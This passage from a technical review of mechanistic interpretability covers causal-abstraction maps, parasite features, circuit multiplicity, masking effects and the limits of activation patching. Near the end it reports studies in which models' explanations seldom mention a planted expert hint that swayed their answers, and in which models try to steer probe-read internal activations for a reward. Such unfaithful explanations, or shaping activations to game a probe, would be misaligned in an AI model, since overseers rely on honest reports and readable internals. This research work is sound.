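| Right-hand algorithm | linear | 65% | 100% |
| Either one | non-linear | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

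Linear maps identified the algorithm that the researchers had put in the network. The non-linear maps fitted both algorithms about equally well, so their scores could not show which one a network used.

Non-linear maps succeeded even on untrained networks. On the equality task, the most complex map reached over 80% interchange accuracy in a small network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%. On the indirect-object task, the algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or second person named. Non-linear maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of all four sizes tested from Pythia, a family of open language models.

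These models cannot do the task, which breaks the fifth assumption, so the theorem does not cover them. The ability to pick the right name must have come largely from training the map. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own during training. The 410-million-parameter model began to pick the right name at around step 3,000, while an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start.

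A third algorithm for the equality task stores the first object and does everything else in one step. No map scored much above 50% for it, although the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists. A non-linear map could fit 1,000 training examples of this algorithm almost perfectly but not 1.28 million, so it probably lacked the capacity to represent the function described in the proof. A low score can therefore result from a weak map as well as a wrong algorithm.

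### Unseen inputs and random networks

Testing a map on new examples can reveal whether it has memorised its training examples. The main indirect-object experiment tested on new sentences but reused the names from training. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing, the non-linear map failed on the randomly initialised model. It remained perfect on the trained model, where the linear map also did reasonably well.

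This is good evidence that the trained model contributes something the random one does not. But the test assumes that a spurious map will fail on whatever the researcher has held out. The map that scored over 80% on the random equality network also passed a test on new inputs from the same distribution as the training inputs. Changing the names worked better because it removed something the map had evidently relied on, and researchers may not always know what that is.

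Geiger and colleagues also argue that questions about implementation are best explored through generalisation and prediction. They imagine a network that mistakes one pair of different objects for a matching pair. An algorithm that includes this exception would have higher interchange accuracy than a simpler algorithm without it. The simpler one may still be the better explanation, partly because ascribing simple algorithms may generally lead to better predictions and partly because it lets us call the exception an error.

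Another check is to train the same kind of map on a network with random weights. If it scores as well there as on the trained network, its score is weak evidence about what training produced. By this standard, the linear map's result on Pythia is informative and the eight-layer map's is not. The comparison assumes that a map can score well for an algorithm the network doesn't implement about as easily in a random network as in a trained one. That may be wrong, because training creates directions that control the output, and a map can use them.

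### Are linear maps safe?

The most common reply to the theorem is to allow only linear maps. Linear maps could not make the second equality algorithm look like the first, and they identified the right algorithm in the networks with known variables. But the restriction assumes that networks encode the relevant variables linearly, and a linear search will miss any that are encoded non-linearly. Researchers have found clearly non-linear codes in small recurrent networks, though in 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable encoded this way in a pretrained large language model.

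Linear maps can also find variables that a model does not use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine taking a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number and adding a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections. Gender does not determine whether this model writes "is" or "are", but a linear map can make it seem to.

Let g be the inert gender signal, which is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". Let n be the signal that controls the verb. The verb is plural if n is above zero. Both subjects are singular, so n = −1 for each. The map recodes (g, n) as (g, n − g), and we patch the first coordinate.

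| Run | (g, n) | Recoded | Verb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recipient, "The man" | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) | is |
| Donor, "The woman" | (1, −1) | (1, −2) | is |
| Recipient after the patch | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | are |

The map has turned a difference in gender into a shift of the state along the direction that controls number. The researchers call the result a parasite feature. It resembles the dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues described, but here the model ordinarily uses the direction that changes the output. The model could also use the gender signal for something else, such as choosing a pronoun.

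They prove that such an invertible linear map exists if one direction separates the inputs into two classes, each class is clustered tightly enough along that direction, and another direction controls the output. Under stricter conditions, the same holds for rotations, the maps that distributed alignment search normally uses.

The researchers then found parasite features in real models. They used a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates, which is only slightly more flexible than a rotation alone. With this map, they made the subject's gender control the number of the verb in Pythia-1b. That mechanism is implausible, but their second case had looked plausible. *MIB* includes the hypothesis that models add two-digit numbers with a variable for carrying the one. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed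 to find this variable in Llama-3.1-8B, which answers over 99% of these sums correctly, but the more flexible map succeeded.

Two further checks suggest that the model does not add this way. The first was to move states around within the map's two dimensions and record the outputs. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one direction, but moving a state in a perpendicular direction changed the answer by ten. By contrast, for a feature the model does use, whether the subject is singular or plural, each input's state already lay in the region that produced that input's output.

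The second check removed the two dimensions. Accuracy on the sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing two random dimensions. This does not prove that the dimensions were unused, because models can compensate for damage. A real carry variable could also still exist elsewhere in a non-linear form.

Looking for a nonsensical variable in the same trained model is a more useful control than testing on held-out sums or using a random network. The map had already passed a test on held-out sums, so another would not have exposed the problem. A random network probably would not have either, since it has no direction that changes the answer by ten. Sutter and colleagues found that the same kind of map could use the carry signal to change answers by amounts other than ten, which no correct method of addition would do.

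## How many circuits can explain the same behaviour?

Many circuits may be able to produce one behaviour, just as many internal states can lead to one output. Published studies usually describe only one circuit for each behaviour, such as the one for the Mary-and-John task. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether there can be more than one, using networks small enough to search almost exhaustively.

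### Every explanation of a tiny network

One of the networks Méloux and colleagues studied computes XOR and has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They looked for explanations of it in two ways.

The first approach started with circuits. The researchers deleted everything outside a candidate circuit, ran the remainder as a standalone network, and accepted the circuit if it got every test example right. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in an accepted circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted the neuron's activations. They accepted 85 circuits and found an average of 535.8 readings for each, which makes 45,543 explanations.

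The second was to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. A network can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and a network of this depth has room for 56 such formulas. Méloux and colleagues chose two algorithms and tried to match each one's intermediate steps to groups of neurons. Both algorithms fitted, and 159 matches had perfect interchange accuracy. These matches needed nothing as elaborate as the arbitrary recodings of the network's states used in the proof that any algorithm can fit any network.

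As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match for an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit with exactly one interpretation. The circuit counts are too low, because the researchers skipped any circuit that kept 70% or more of the network.

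Some of these explanations are not meaningfully different. Adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit, and the same algorithm in a different group of neurons counts as a separate explanation. XOR is also a very simple task, with only four combinations of inputs and one binary answer. When Méloux and colleagues increased the number of gates that networks were trained to compute at once from one to four, the number of explanations fell.

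The last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits. Counting every circuit in the whole network was not possible, but the network has at least that many valid ones if its earlier layers contain any. Preferring the simplest explanation did not help much, because sparsity never narrowed the candidates to one.

### Causes that mask each other

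Language models are far too large for this kind of search. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between components, so researchers usually ablate or patch one component or connection at a time and keep those that affect the behaviour. Mueller explains why testing them one at a time can miss real causes.

In a standard philosophical example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. Taking away one rock changes nothing, so a test of one rock at a time would find that neither broke the bottle. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The OR gate works the same way, and neurons can approximate one if two of them, with activations a₁ and a₂, feed a third whose activation levels off near 1:

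B = 1 / (1 + exp(5 − 10(a₁ + a₂)))

| a₁ | a₂ | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | above 0.999 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.993 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.993 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.007 |

Removing either neuron lowers B by less than 0.01. Mueller therefore recommends also activating components in runs where they are inactive, which would reveal both neurons here. Ablating several components together would also reveal them, but GPT-2 small's 144 heads already form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples to test.

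A different problem arises if Suzy's rock arrives first. Billy's rock then does nothing, but it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had not thrown hers. The backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small are like Billy's rock, because they contribute little, and so seem irrelevant, until someone ablates the regular ones. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that later parts of a model similarly compensate for the loss of an important head or layer, and named this the Hydra effect. Ablation still detects the regular component in such cases, but it can understate that component's contribution. If a head adds 3 to the logit difference and ablating it leads later heads to add 2, the measured fall is only 1.

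Measuring effects only at the output can also miss how a model builds its intermediate results. Pythia-70M, a small open language model, has a feature that helps it continue a numbered list. An earlier circuit for this behaviour included the feature but nothing that fed into it. When Mueller measured effects on the feature itself, he found a chain from detectors for single numbers to detectors for increasing sequences.

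In 2024, Mueller noted that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, where effects usually add up and so remain partly detectable. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, have since found a masking pattern in GPT-2 small. On the Mary-and-John task, removing any one of three connections left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%, so testing one connection at a time would miss all three.

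The three connections, however, form a single path from the input through the first MLP and head 10.7 to the output, so this is not a simple case of two rocks. One cut should already break the path, and it is unclear why a second does so much more harm. An accuracy of 31% is also worse than guessing between two names, so the cuts did more than remove information.

Masking helps explain why searches return different circuits. ACDC, a widely used automated method, tests connections one at a time and deletes those whose removal hardly changes the output. In the example with two neurons, it would delete whichever neuron it tested first and then have to keep the other. Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which ACDC tested the heads within each layer. The resulting circuits had about 353 connections on average. Of the 608 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, only 174 appeared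 in all of them.

### Two circuits with little in common

Chen and colleagues also deliberately searched for different circuits. After finding one for the Mary-and-John task, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, or 4.1% of the connections in either. Random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. When every connection outside a circuit was set to zero, each circuit gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in every test sentence.

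They conclude that both circuits are active whenever the model does the task, but their evidence is too weak to show this. The search selected connections by their effect on the output with about 96% of the network switched off. It could have assembled a working circuit from parts that do not work together in ordinary runs, much as optimised edits made randomly chosen heads control truthfulness. When the researchers removed the first circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's connections remained. If the circuits were like the two rocks, the second should have preserved the behaviour, unless the 96 shared connections were essential or the rest of the network interfered.

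How different the circuits can be also depends on how much they have to reproduce. With another search method, the least similar pair of circuits shared 6% of their connections when they only had to get the name right, and 34% when they had to match the full model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Requiring a closer match shrinks the set of acceptable circuits, just as it shrinks the set of states that count as producing the same output.

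### Different circuits, similar accuracy

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether circuits that look different also behave differently. They kept the task the same and varied only how common the words were. The model reads five words, a target word, ten other words, and the first five again, and should then repeat the target. They used ACDC to extract circuits from five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) for four bands of word frequency and a mixed control. Three runs for each combination of model and condition gave 75 circuits.

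In the largest model, circuits for different bands shared only 37% of their connections on average, but repeated extractions for the same band shared only 38%. The low overlap between bands is therefore not good evidence of specialisation.

To test for specialisation, the researchers started with the strict core, the connections that appeared in all five conditions, and added those found for only one band. The added connections raised accuracy on other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own, which suggests little specialisation. In the models above 70 million parameters, connections found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the strict core lacked. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

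This test can detect real specialisation. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy an answer from the prompt or recall a memorised one, depending on the first token. Connections specific to one of these rules gave no benefit on the other.

Some of their other evidence is less convincing. They copied residual-stream states at the final position between runs with common and rare words, and all but the smallest model gave the donor run's answer at least 94% of the time. But these figures are for each model's best layer, which was the last layer in three of the five models. A patch there almost guarantees the donor run's answer, whatever circuit produced it.

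The circuits were not fully interchangeable either. In the largest model, circuits extracted with rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits extracted with common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this difference to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the circuits for common words.

### Different circuits, different mistakes

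Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts would file the same account of a system's general logic, which the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document. Mahale varied the analysis of GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task by combining published choices of search method, ablation, corrupted prompt, metric, size threshold, prompt wording and random seed. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit.

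A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and the layers it mainly used. The statements differed for 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement, with 41.1% of the total, described a circuit that mainly used the early layers, and the next most common, with 28.5%, described one that mainly used the late layers.

Much of this disagreement was about size. When Mahale dropped size from the statement and compared only circuits with the same number of connections, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the layers, versus 38.2% for random circuits. The discovered circuits therefore carry some information about the model, but not enough to ensure that two analysts would get the same answer.

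The circuits also made different mistakes. Two circuits agreed on whether a given sentence came out right or wrong 60.3% of the time, but circuits with unrelated mistakes would also agree often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Here it was 0.015, which implies a chance agreement of about 59.7%. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable and presents this as an answer to Bayat Makou and colleagues.

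### Do the two studies conflict?

Part of the difference comes from which circuits the two studies compared. In Mahale's study, 2,492 of the 7,561 circuits had only ten connections, and accuracy among circuits of this size was about 51%, close to guessing. Such circuits do not explain the behaviour, so their disagreement is unsurprising. More than half of all the circuits came from a metric that usually measures how much damage is done by removing a circuit, and a circuit can score well on this without working alone. By contrast, Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits for models above 70 million parameters all recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy.

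But poor circuits cannot be the whole explanation, because κ stayed below 0.05 at every size, even where accuracy reached 95%. Agreement there was 92%, which sounds high until we work out what chance would give. If two circuits each have accuracy p and make unrelated mistakes, they agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

For p = 0.95, this is about 91%.

The same calculation weakens one of Bayat Makou and colleagues' results. They report that pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples in the four larger models. The circuits' average accuracy on their own bands ranged from 88% to 96% across these models. At that accuracy, pairs would agree on 79% to 92% of examples even if their mistakes were unrelated, so these circuits too may fail on different examples.

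The results therefore conflict mostly because the papers use different tests of whether circuits are the same. Bayat Makou and colleagues show that average accuracy carries over from one set of words to another, while Mahale shows that circuits with similar accuracy can fail on different sentences. Both findings can be true of the same circuits, but Mahale's counts against the stronger claim that a search samples from a set of circuits that behave identically on every input.

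Neither result settles whether the circuits use the same mechanism. Circuits with similar accuracy can use different algorithms, as the XOR networks show, and circuits that make different mistakes can still share an algorithm if each search leaves out different supporting parts, or if ablating the rest of the model disrupts its processing of different sentences. Calculating κ for Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits, and repeating their transfer test on Mahale's accurate ones, would make the comparison fairer. Mahale has tested only one model and one task so far, although a replication on Pythia-160M is planned.

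How similar circuits are also depends on the size of their parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that, in models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, circuits made of whole components were similar across examples of a task but also across unrelated tasks, because they contained largely the same MLPs. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied from one example to the next.

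### Is any working circuit good enough?

Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets us predict and control the behaviour well enough. Classical mechanics is a precedent, since its Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

The reply works for some purposes. Someone who wants to predict a model's answers on inputs like those already tested can use any circuit that was accurate on the tested inputs. Someone who wants to produce a certain output needs only one intervention that works. If two non-overlapping sets of neurons can each flip an answer, like those Yavuz found, either set will do.

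Preventing an output is harder. If two routes are each sufficient, blocking one leaves the behaviour intact, and a circuit that contains only that route does not show that the other exists. The reply also fails when the goal is to document how a system works, because an account that places most of the computation in the early layers and one that places it in the late layers cannot both be correct.

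Circuits can make different predictions when the inputs change, unlike the two formulations of mechanics. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing features such as the syntax or the number of items. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on others, using GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7.

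One of the tasks lists which object is in which box and then asks what a certain box contains. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first object on the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Two researchers who chose different questions could each find a circuit with high faithfulness and make conflicting predictions about the rest of the task. Similarly, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) found that the published circuit for the Mary-and-John task fails systematically on some ordinary inputs.

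Testing on a wider range of inputs will expose such failures, but a high score on mixed inputs does not mean that the model handles them all in the same way. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit in Llama using an equal mixture of addition and box questions. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit found for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit found for boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. Nearly all of the mixed circuit's connections also appeared in at least one of the separate circuits, so it had apparently combined two mechanisms.

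Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples by which connections matter for each, then finding a separate circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about where the model's mechanisms differ, to be tested by checking whether each group's circuit fails on the other groups' examples.

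## Which comparison does a given claim need?

A circuit that predicts a model's answers well may still be a poor account of how the model produces them, so the evidence a claim needs depends on what it asserts. Joshi and colleagues want every causal claim about a model's internals to specify:

- the estimand, which is the quantity that would answer the question, such as the change in refusals when a layer's state takes a fixed value
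- the intervention class, which is the set of changes to the model that the claim is about
- the equivalence class, which is the set of hypotheses that the evidence cannot separate.

Two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised, illustrate an equivalence class. You can't tell them apart by looking at them or weighing them, but you can with a magnet. Similarly, one successful patch shows that a site can shift the output, but not whether that site is the only route or one of several.

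Joshi and colleagues labelled 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could take about half of them as claiming more than the evidence supported. That judgement depended on their interpretation of verbs such as "encodes", which the papers may have used loosely. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. The papers often cited scores such as faithfulness as causal support without stating what would have to be true for those scores to rule out other explanations.

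A claim's intended use determines how many hypotheses the evidence must rule out. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may only require finding a group of related concepts, while editing one fact requires separating it from the rest.

### Four common claims

| Claim | Suitable reference | Result that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This part carries the intermediate fact | Input-matched: donors that change the fact, including some with the recipient's answer | The recipient answers its own question using the donor's fact |
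| This part carries the answer | Output-matched: varied donors that share an answer but little else | The recipient gives the donor's answer, however the donor reached it |
| This part can control the answer | Output-matched: any state that produces the wanted answer | One success, in the context the claim covers |
| This part is necessary | Input-matched: donors without the information that the part is supposed to supply | The original run loses its answer, under a stated rule for how the rest of the model may respond |

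The claim about control is the easiest to support because it doesn't depend on what the successful state represents. A prompt must be able to produce that state if the claim is about people who write prompts, but not if it is about people who edit activations. An estimate of the model's state can also be incomplete and still guide edits. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) proves that a linear estimate has to be right only at the starting state and along the directions that the edits can reach. If the edits can change only two of a state's three numbers, a wrong weight on the third does no harm as long as the estimate is right at the starting state.

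### Separating the intermediate fact from the answer

The two claims about what a part carries are easy to confuse because changing a fact usually changes the answer too. For example, if the recipient is "The capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower is", the model should answer "Paris", and the intermediate fact is that the country is France.

The obvious donor is a prompt for the capital of the country with Mount Fuji. If patching a site from this donor makes the model output "Tokyo", the site might carry either the country, Japan, or the answer, "Tokyo". We can distinguish these possibilities by varying the country and the answer independently.

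| Donor | Country | Donor's answer | Prediction if the site carries the country | Prediction if it carries the kind of fact requested | Prediction if it carries the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The capital of the country with the Louvre | France | Paris | Paris | Paris | Paris |
| The Trojan prince who took Helen | none | Paris | unclear | unclear | Paris |
| The currency of the country with the Louvre | France | euro | Paris | euro | euro |
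| The currency of the country with Mount Fuji | Japan | yen | Tokyo | euro | yen |

The currency question about Mount Fuji is the most informative donor, since each hypothesis predicts a different answer. An output of "Tokyo" would be especially good evidence that the site encodes the country, because neither original run gives that answer.

"Yen" would be harder to interpret, because the patched site could carry either the answer itself or both Japan and the request for a currency. The question about Helen, whose answer is also "Paris", can help separate these cases. Patching from it should leave "Paris" in place if the site carries the answer, but would remove both the country and the request if the site carries those. "Paris" would also survive if the patch did nothing, so this result means little unless patching the same site from the question about Japan's currency produces "yen". The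 Trojan prince and the French capital share only a name, so the test suits a site that carries the word "Paris" and could miss one that carries the idea of the city.

### Crossed donors in real models

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". In layers 4 to 12, replacing the state at the city's last token with the state from a prompt about a city in another country changed the answer to that country's capital in 82% to 84% of prompts. Using the state from a prompt about another city in the same country left the answer unchanged.

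Merin concludes that the model uses the country at that token. The patches show that the state there matters, but the answer to every prompt is a capital, and the word "capital" comes before the city, so the state could already encode the capital. A donor prompt whose answer is a currency would help show whether the model uses the country or the capital there.

From layer 12 onwards, a simple classifier could read the country from the state at the last token of the prompt with 92% to 100% accuracy. But replacing the whole state there had no effect through layer 20, so the model did not appear to use the country information at that position.

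Merin separated an intermediate value from the answer more cleanly in arithmetic. Each problem defined a sub-answer b and asked for the result of combining b with another number, k. Some donors had the recipient's answer but a different b and k. For example, suppose the recipient computes 1 + 5 = 6 and the donor 2 + 4 = 6, with b second in each sum. If a site carries only b, patching it should make the recipient compute 1 + 4 = 5, which is neither run's answer. Patching a site that carries only the answer should change nothing.

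When the model answered without writing out its steps, Merin replaced the whole state at every layer at five positions between the equation for b and the token before the answer. This gave the predicted answer in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs, while replacing the state at the token where the two equations differed gave it in 88% to 90%. The model therefore does not seem to carry b forward on its own.

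Donors with the same answer as the recipient can't be used to test whether those five positions carry the answer, so Merin also used donors with the same k but a different b and a different answer. The model then gave the donor's answer in about 8% of pairs. This result doesn't settle whether the positions weakly carry the answer or something that the model later combines with k.

A crossed design can also test more than two hypotheses. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) studies the Ouro models, which run the same layers several times, on questions that require finding the right box and then its colour. The researchers copied attention queries, the vectors that determine where heads look, from a late pass in the donor to the first pass in the recipient. In 45% to 48% of cases, the model gave the colour that the recipient's prompt assigned to the donor's box. It gave the donor's own answer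 in 8% to 13% of cases, below the 25% expected by chance. But in the larger model, about 35% of answers matched the line on which the donor's answer had appeared, so transferring the donor's choice of box does not explain the whole effect.

The information a site carries can also change with depth. According to *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses* (2026), earlier work by Variengien and Winsor found that patches at middle layers led the recipient to compute an answer from its own prompt, while patches at late layers copied the donor's output. In the illustration, a middle-layer patch would produce "euro" and a late-layer patch would produce "yen".

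### Combinations that single patches do not reach

Even with well-chosen donors, we cannot separate some hypotheses by patching only one site at a time. Suppose that patching a head raises the logit difference by 0.5, and we want to know whether it would still do so if an earlier head had also changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, explain that single-site patching generally cannot settle this, because it covers too few combinations of states.

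Let site A feed site B, and summarise their states by the numbers a and b, both 0 in the clean run. Suppose that when we patch A, B recomputes so that b = a. Patching A then reaches only states with b = a, and patching B reaches only states with a = 0. Now consider two rules for the output:

Rule 1: a + b

Rule 2: a + b + a(b − a)

The extra term in rule 2 is zero whenever a = 0 or b = a, so the rules give the same result for every state that single-site patching can produce.

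| Intervention | (a, b) | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 2 and let B recompute | (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| Set B to 3 | (0, 3) | 3 | 3 |
| Set A to 2 and hold B at its clean value | (2, 0) | 2 | −2 |
| Set A to 2 and B to 3 | (2, 3) | 5 | 7 |

With two sites, single-site patching leaves three of the ten dimensions of a cubic polynomial, or 30%, undetermined. A cubic in two variables has ten coefficients, but along one line of states it reduces to a cubic in one variable, which has four. Single-site patching covers two such lines, which share the clean state, so the data impose 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 constraints. With five sites, the data impose 16 constraints on 56 coefficients, which leaves 71.4% undetermined.

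These figures assume that B responds linearly to A. In 185 runs with GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, Kadu and colleagues found no cubic rule that single-site patching would miss entirely. But in 171 of the runs, an extra cubic term was more than ten times larger in mean square when they patched both sites instead of one, so it would have been much easier to detect. This does not mean that the models contain such a term.

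A fair comparison also requires the patches to go equally far from the clean state. When the single-site patches went further than the joint ones, the joint patches seemed to constrain some hypotheses less well in 105 of the 185 runs. Matching the ranges reduced this to nine runs.

### Does a name mover's effect carry over?

To test directly whether B's effect depends on A, let Y(u, v) be the logit difference with A's output forced to u and B's to v, and write 0 for a site's clean output. While A is clean, B's effect is Y(0, v) − Y(0, 0). After A changes to u, B's effect is Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0). The four-point contrast is the difference between these effects:

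T(u, v) = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

If the output is a sum of separate contributions, p(u) + q(v), the terms cancel and T is zero. For the rules above, with u = 2 and v = 3, T is 5 − 2 − 3 + 0 = 0 under rule 1 and 7 + 2 − 3 + 0 = 6 under rule 2. B recomputes when we patch A, so ordinary patching does not give us Y(u, 0) or Y(u, v), and each pair of states needs two extra runs.

Kadu and colleagues measured this contrast on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. Site A was an S-inhibition head, which steers the name movers away from the repeated name, and site B was a name mover. They tested 31 combinations of head pair and prompt, each with 256 pairs of states. Changing the S-inhibition head altered the name mover's effect by a median of 2.62% of its typical size (root mean square over states). The largest departure within a combination was typically 17.4%, so the effect carried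 over well on average but less reliably for individual states.

They then preregistered a replication on 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates. In all eight templates, the median departure was below 0.10 logits and below 1% of the range of the name mover's effect. The second threshold is looser than it sounds because the range in the original experiment was about 6.5 times the typical effect, so 1% of the range would be about 6.5% of the typical effect.

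The replication also included early heads with no known role in the task, as controls. All 281 measurements for the published heads exceeded ten times the numerical noise level, but only 111 of 268 did for the control heads. Most of the control heads' contrasts were therefore too small to distinguish from noise, which left the planned comparison unresolved. Because the preregistered rule required every criterion to pass, Kadu and colleagues still treat the whole result as exploratory.

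Forcing a name mover's output stops the S-inhibition heads from changing what it writes, so the experiment leaves out their usual influence. The small contrast means only that the two heads' outputs, once fixed, combine almost additively.

### Necessary, given what the rest does

Interactions can be much larger when the rest of the model is allowed to change in response. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar four-run formula on the same task, but compares one head with everything that bypasses it. Its donors were sentences with three unrelated names.

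Restoring head 9.9 in the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, the most of any head. Corrupting it in the clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, which ranked twelfth. A researcher could report that the head matters a great deal or rather little, depending on which run they patched. The interaction is the second effect minus the first, or −2.281.

The choice of donor prompt affects how closely the rankings from restoring and corrupting heads agree. Their correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompts only swapped the names. With three unrelated names, it fell to 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. Closely matched prompts change less of the model at once, which leaves less room for interactions.

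Joshi and colleagues classify necessity as a counterfactual claim about a particular input, which average effects cannot establish. In a network, we can rerun that input with a different state, so the main difficulty is deciding what to hold fixed. We can let later heads recompute to test whether the model can do without a head, or hold them at their original values to test how much the head contributed to the original run.

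Ablating the name movers raises the effect of head 10.2, one of the backup heads, from 0.05 to 0.31. The effect of a group of heads can also depend on which other heads are ablated. Ablating the 26 heads in the published circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads add 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit is intact, but push the model towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated. We therefore need to specify the state of the circuit before we can say whether those heads help.

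### Controls that scramble the variable

A patch or edit can also change the output for reasons unrelated to the variable in the claim. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes comparing each result with a control that keeps the procedure but removes the variable's identity.

The experiments used multiple-choice questions with an added sentence that attributed a wrong answer to an expert. In three models, this sentence made the wrong answer 64 to 68 percentage points more common, but the models seldom mentioned the expert when asked to explain their choice. This leaves open whether the computation behind the explanation still depended on which option the expert had named.

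One test copied states from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation, which shifted the explanation's next-token probabilities by 0.194 on the study's scale. Copying states from a run in which the expert had named a different option shifted them by 0.189. The difference between the two shifts was indistinguishable from zero. Nearly all of the effect came from inserting another run's states at all, so the 0.194 shift alone is not good evidence of transfer.

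Another test fitted a direction that predicts which option the expert named, then erased that direction from the model's state. In Llama-3.2-3B, the direction predicted the differences between states well, with an R² of about 0.95. Erasing it had the largest effect in the study, but this was only 0.28% of the effect of changing the named option.

Erasing the fitted direction had a clearly larger effect than erasing a random direction drawn to match the spread of the model's states. Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the labels that recorded which option the expert had named, and fitted another direction by the same procedure. Erasing this second direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect could have come from the fitting procedure. The comparison with a random direction would not have revealed this on its own.

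Edit size does not explain the result, because the two fitted directions changed the state by similar amounts. But scrambling also changed the pattern of option pairs used for fitting, so the control did not isolate the variable perfectly.

A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed the test for one kind of edit, but the edits along the real direction were about three times as large as those along the scrambled direction and twelve times as large as those along the random one, so their size could explain the larger effect. Eftekharizadeh treats a failed test as "not established" rather than as evidence that the model ignores the variable, because the explanation might depend on it through a site or encoding that the tests did not cover.

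### Holding the text fixed

If the claim is that a model's internal state changed, the comparison needs to control for the output. In a 2025 study by Li Ji-An and colleagues, models saw sentences labelled by a probe on their activations and then had to imitate one of the labels. The probe's reading moved in the requested direction, which suggested that models can control their internal states. But a model asked to imitate the label for morally good sentences could write about helping people, and those words would move the reading.

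*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) removed this route by telling the model to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model received a score computed from its activations. It was told to maximise the score but not how the score worked. In one condition, for example, activations that the probe classified as positive scored higher, and in another they scored lower.

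Every run should therefore produce the same text, so that the words cannot account for a difference between conditions. Forcing the text into the model's reply, as Ji-An and colleagues also did, does not fully solve the problem, because the model's state could still reflect a plan for the sentence it would otherwise have written.

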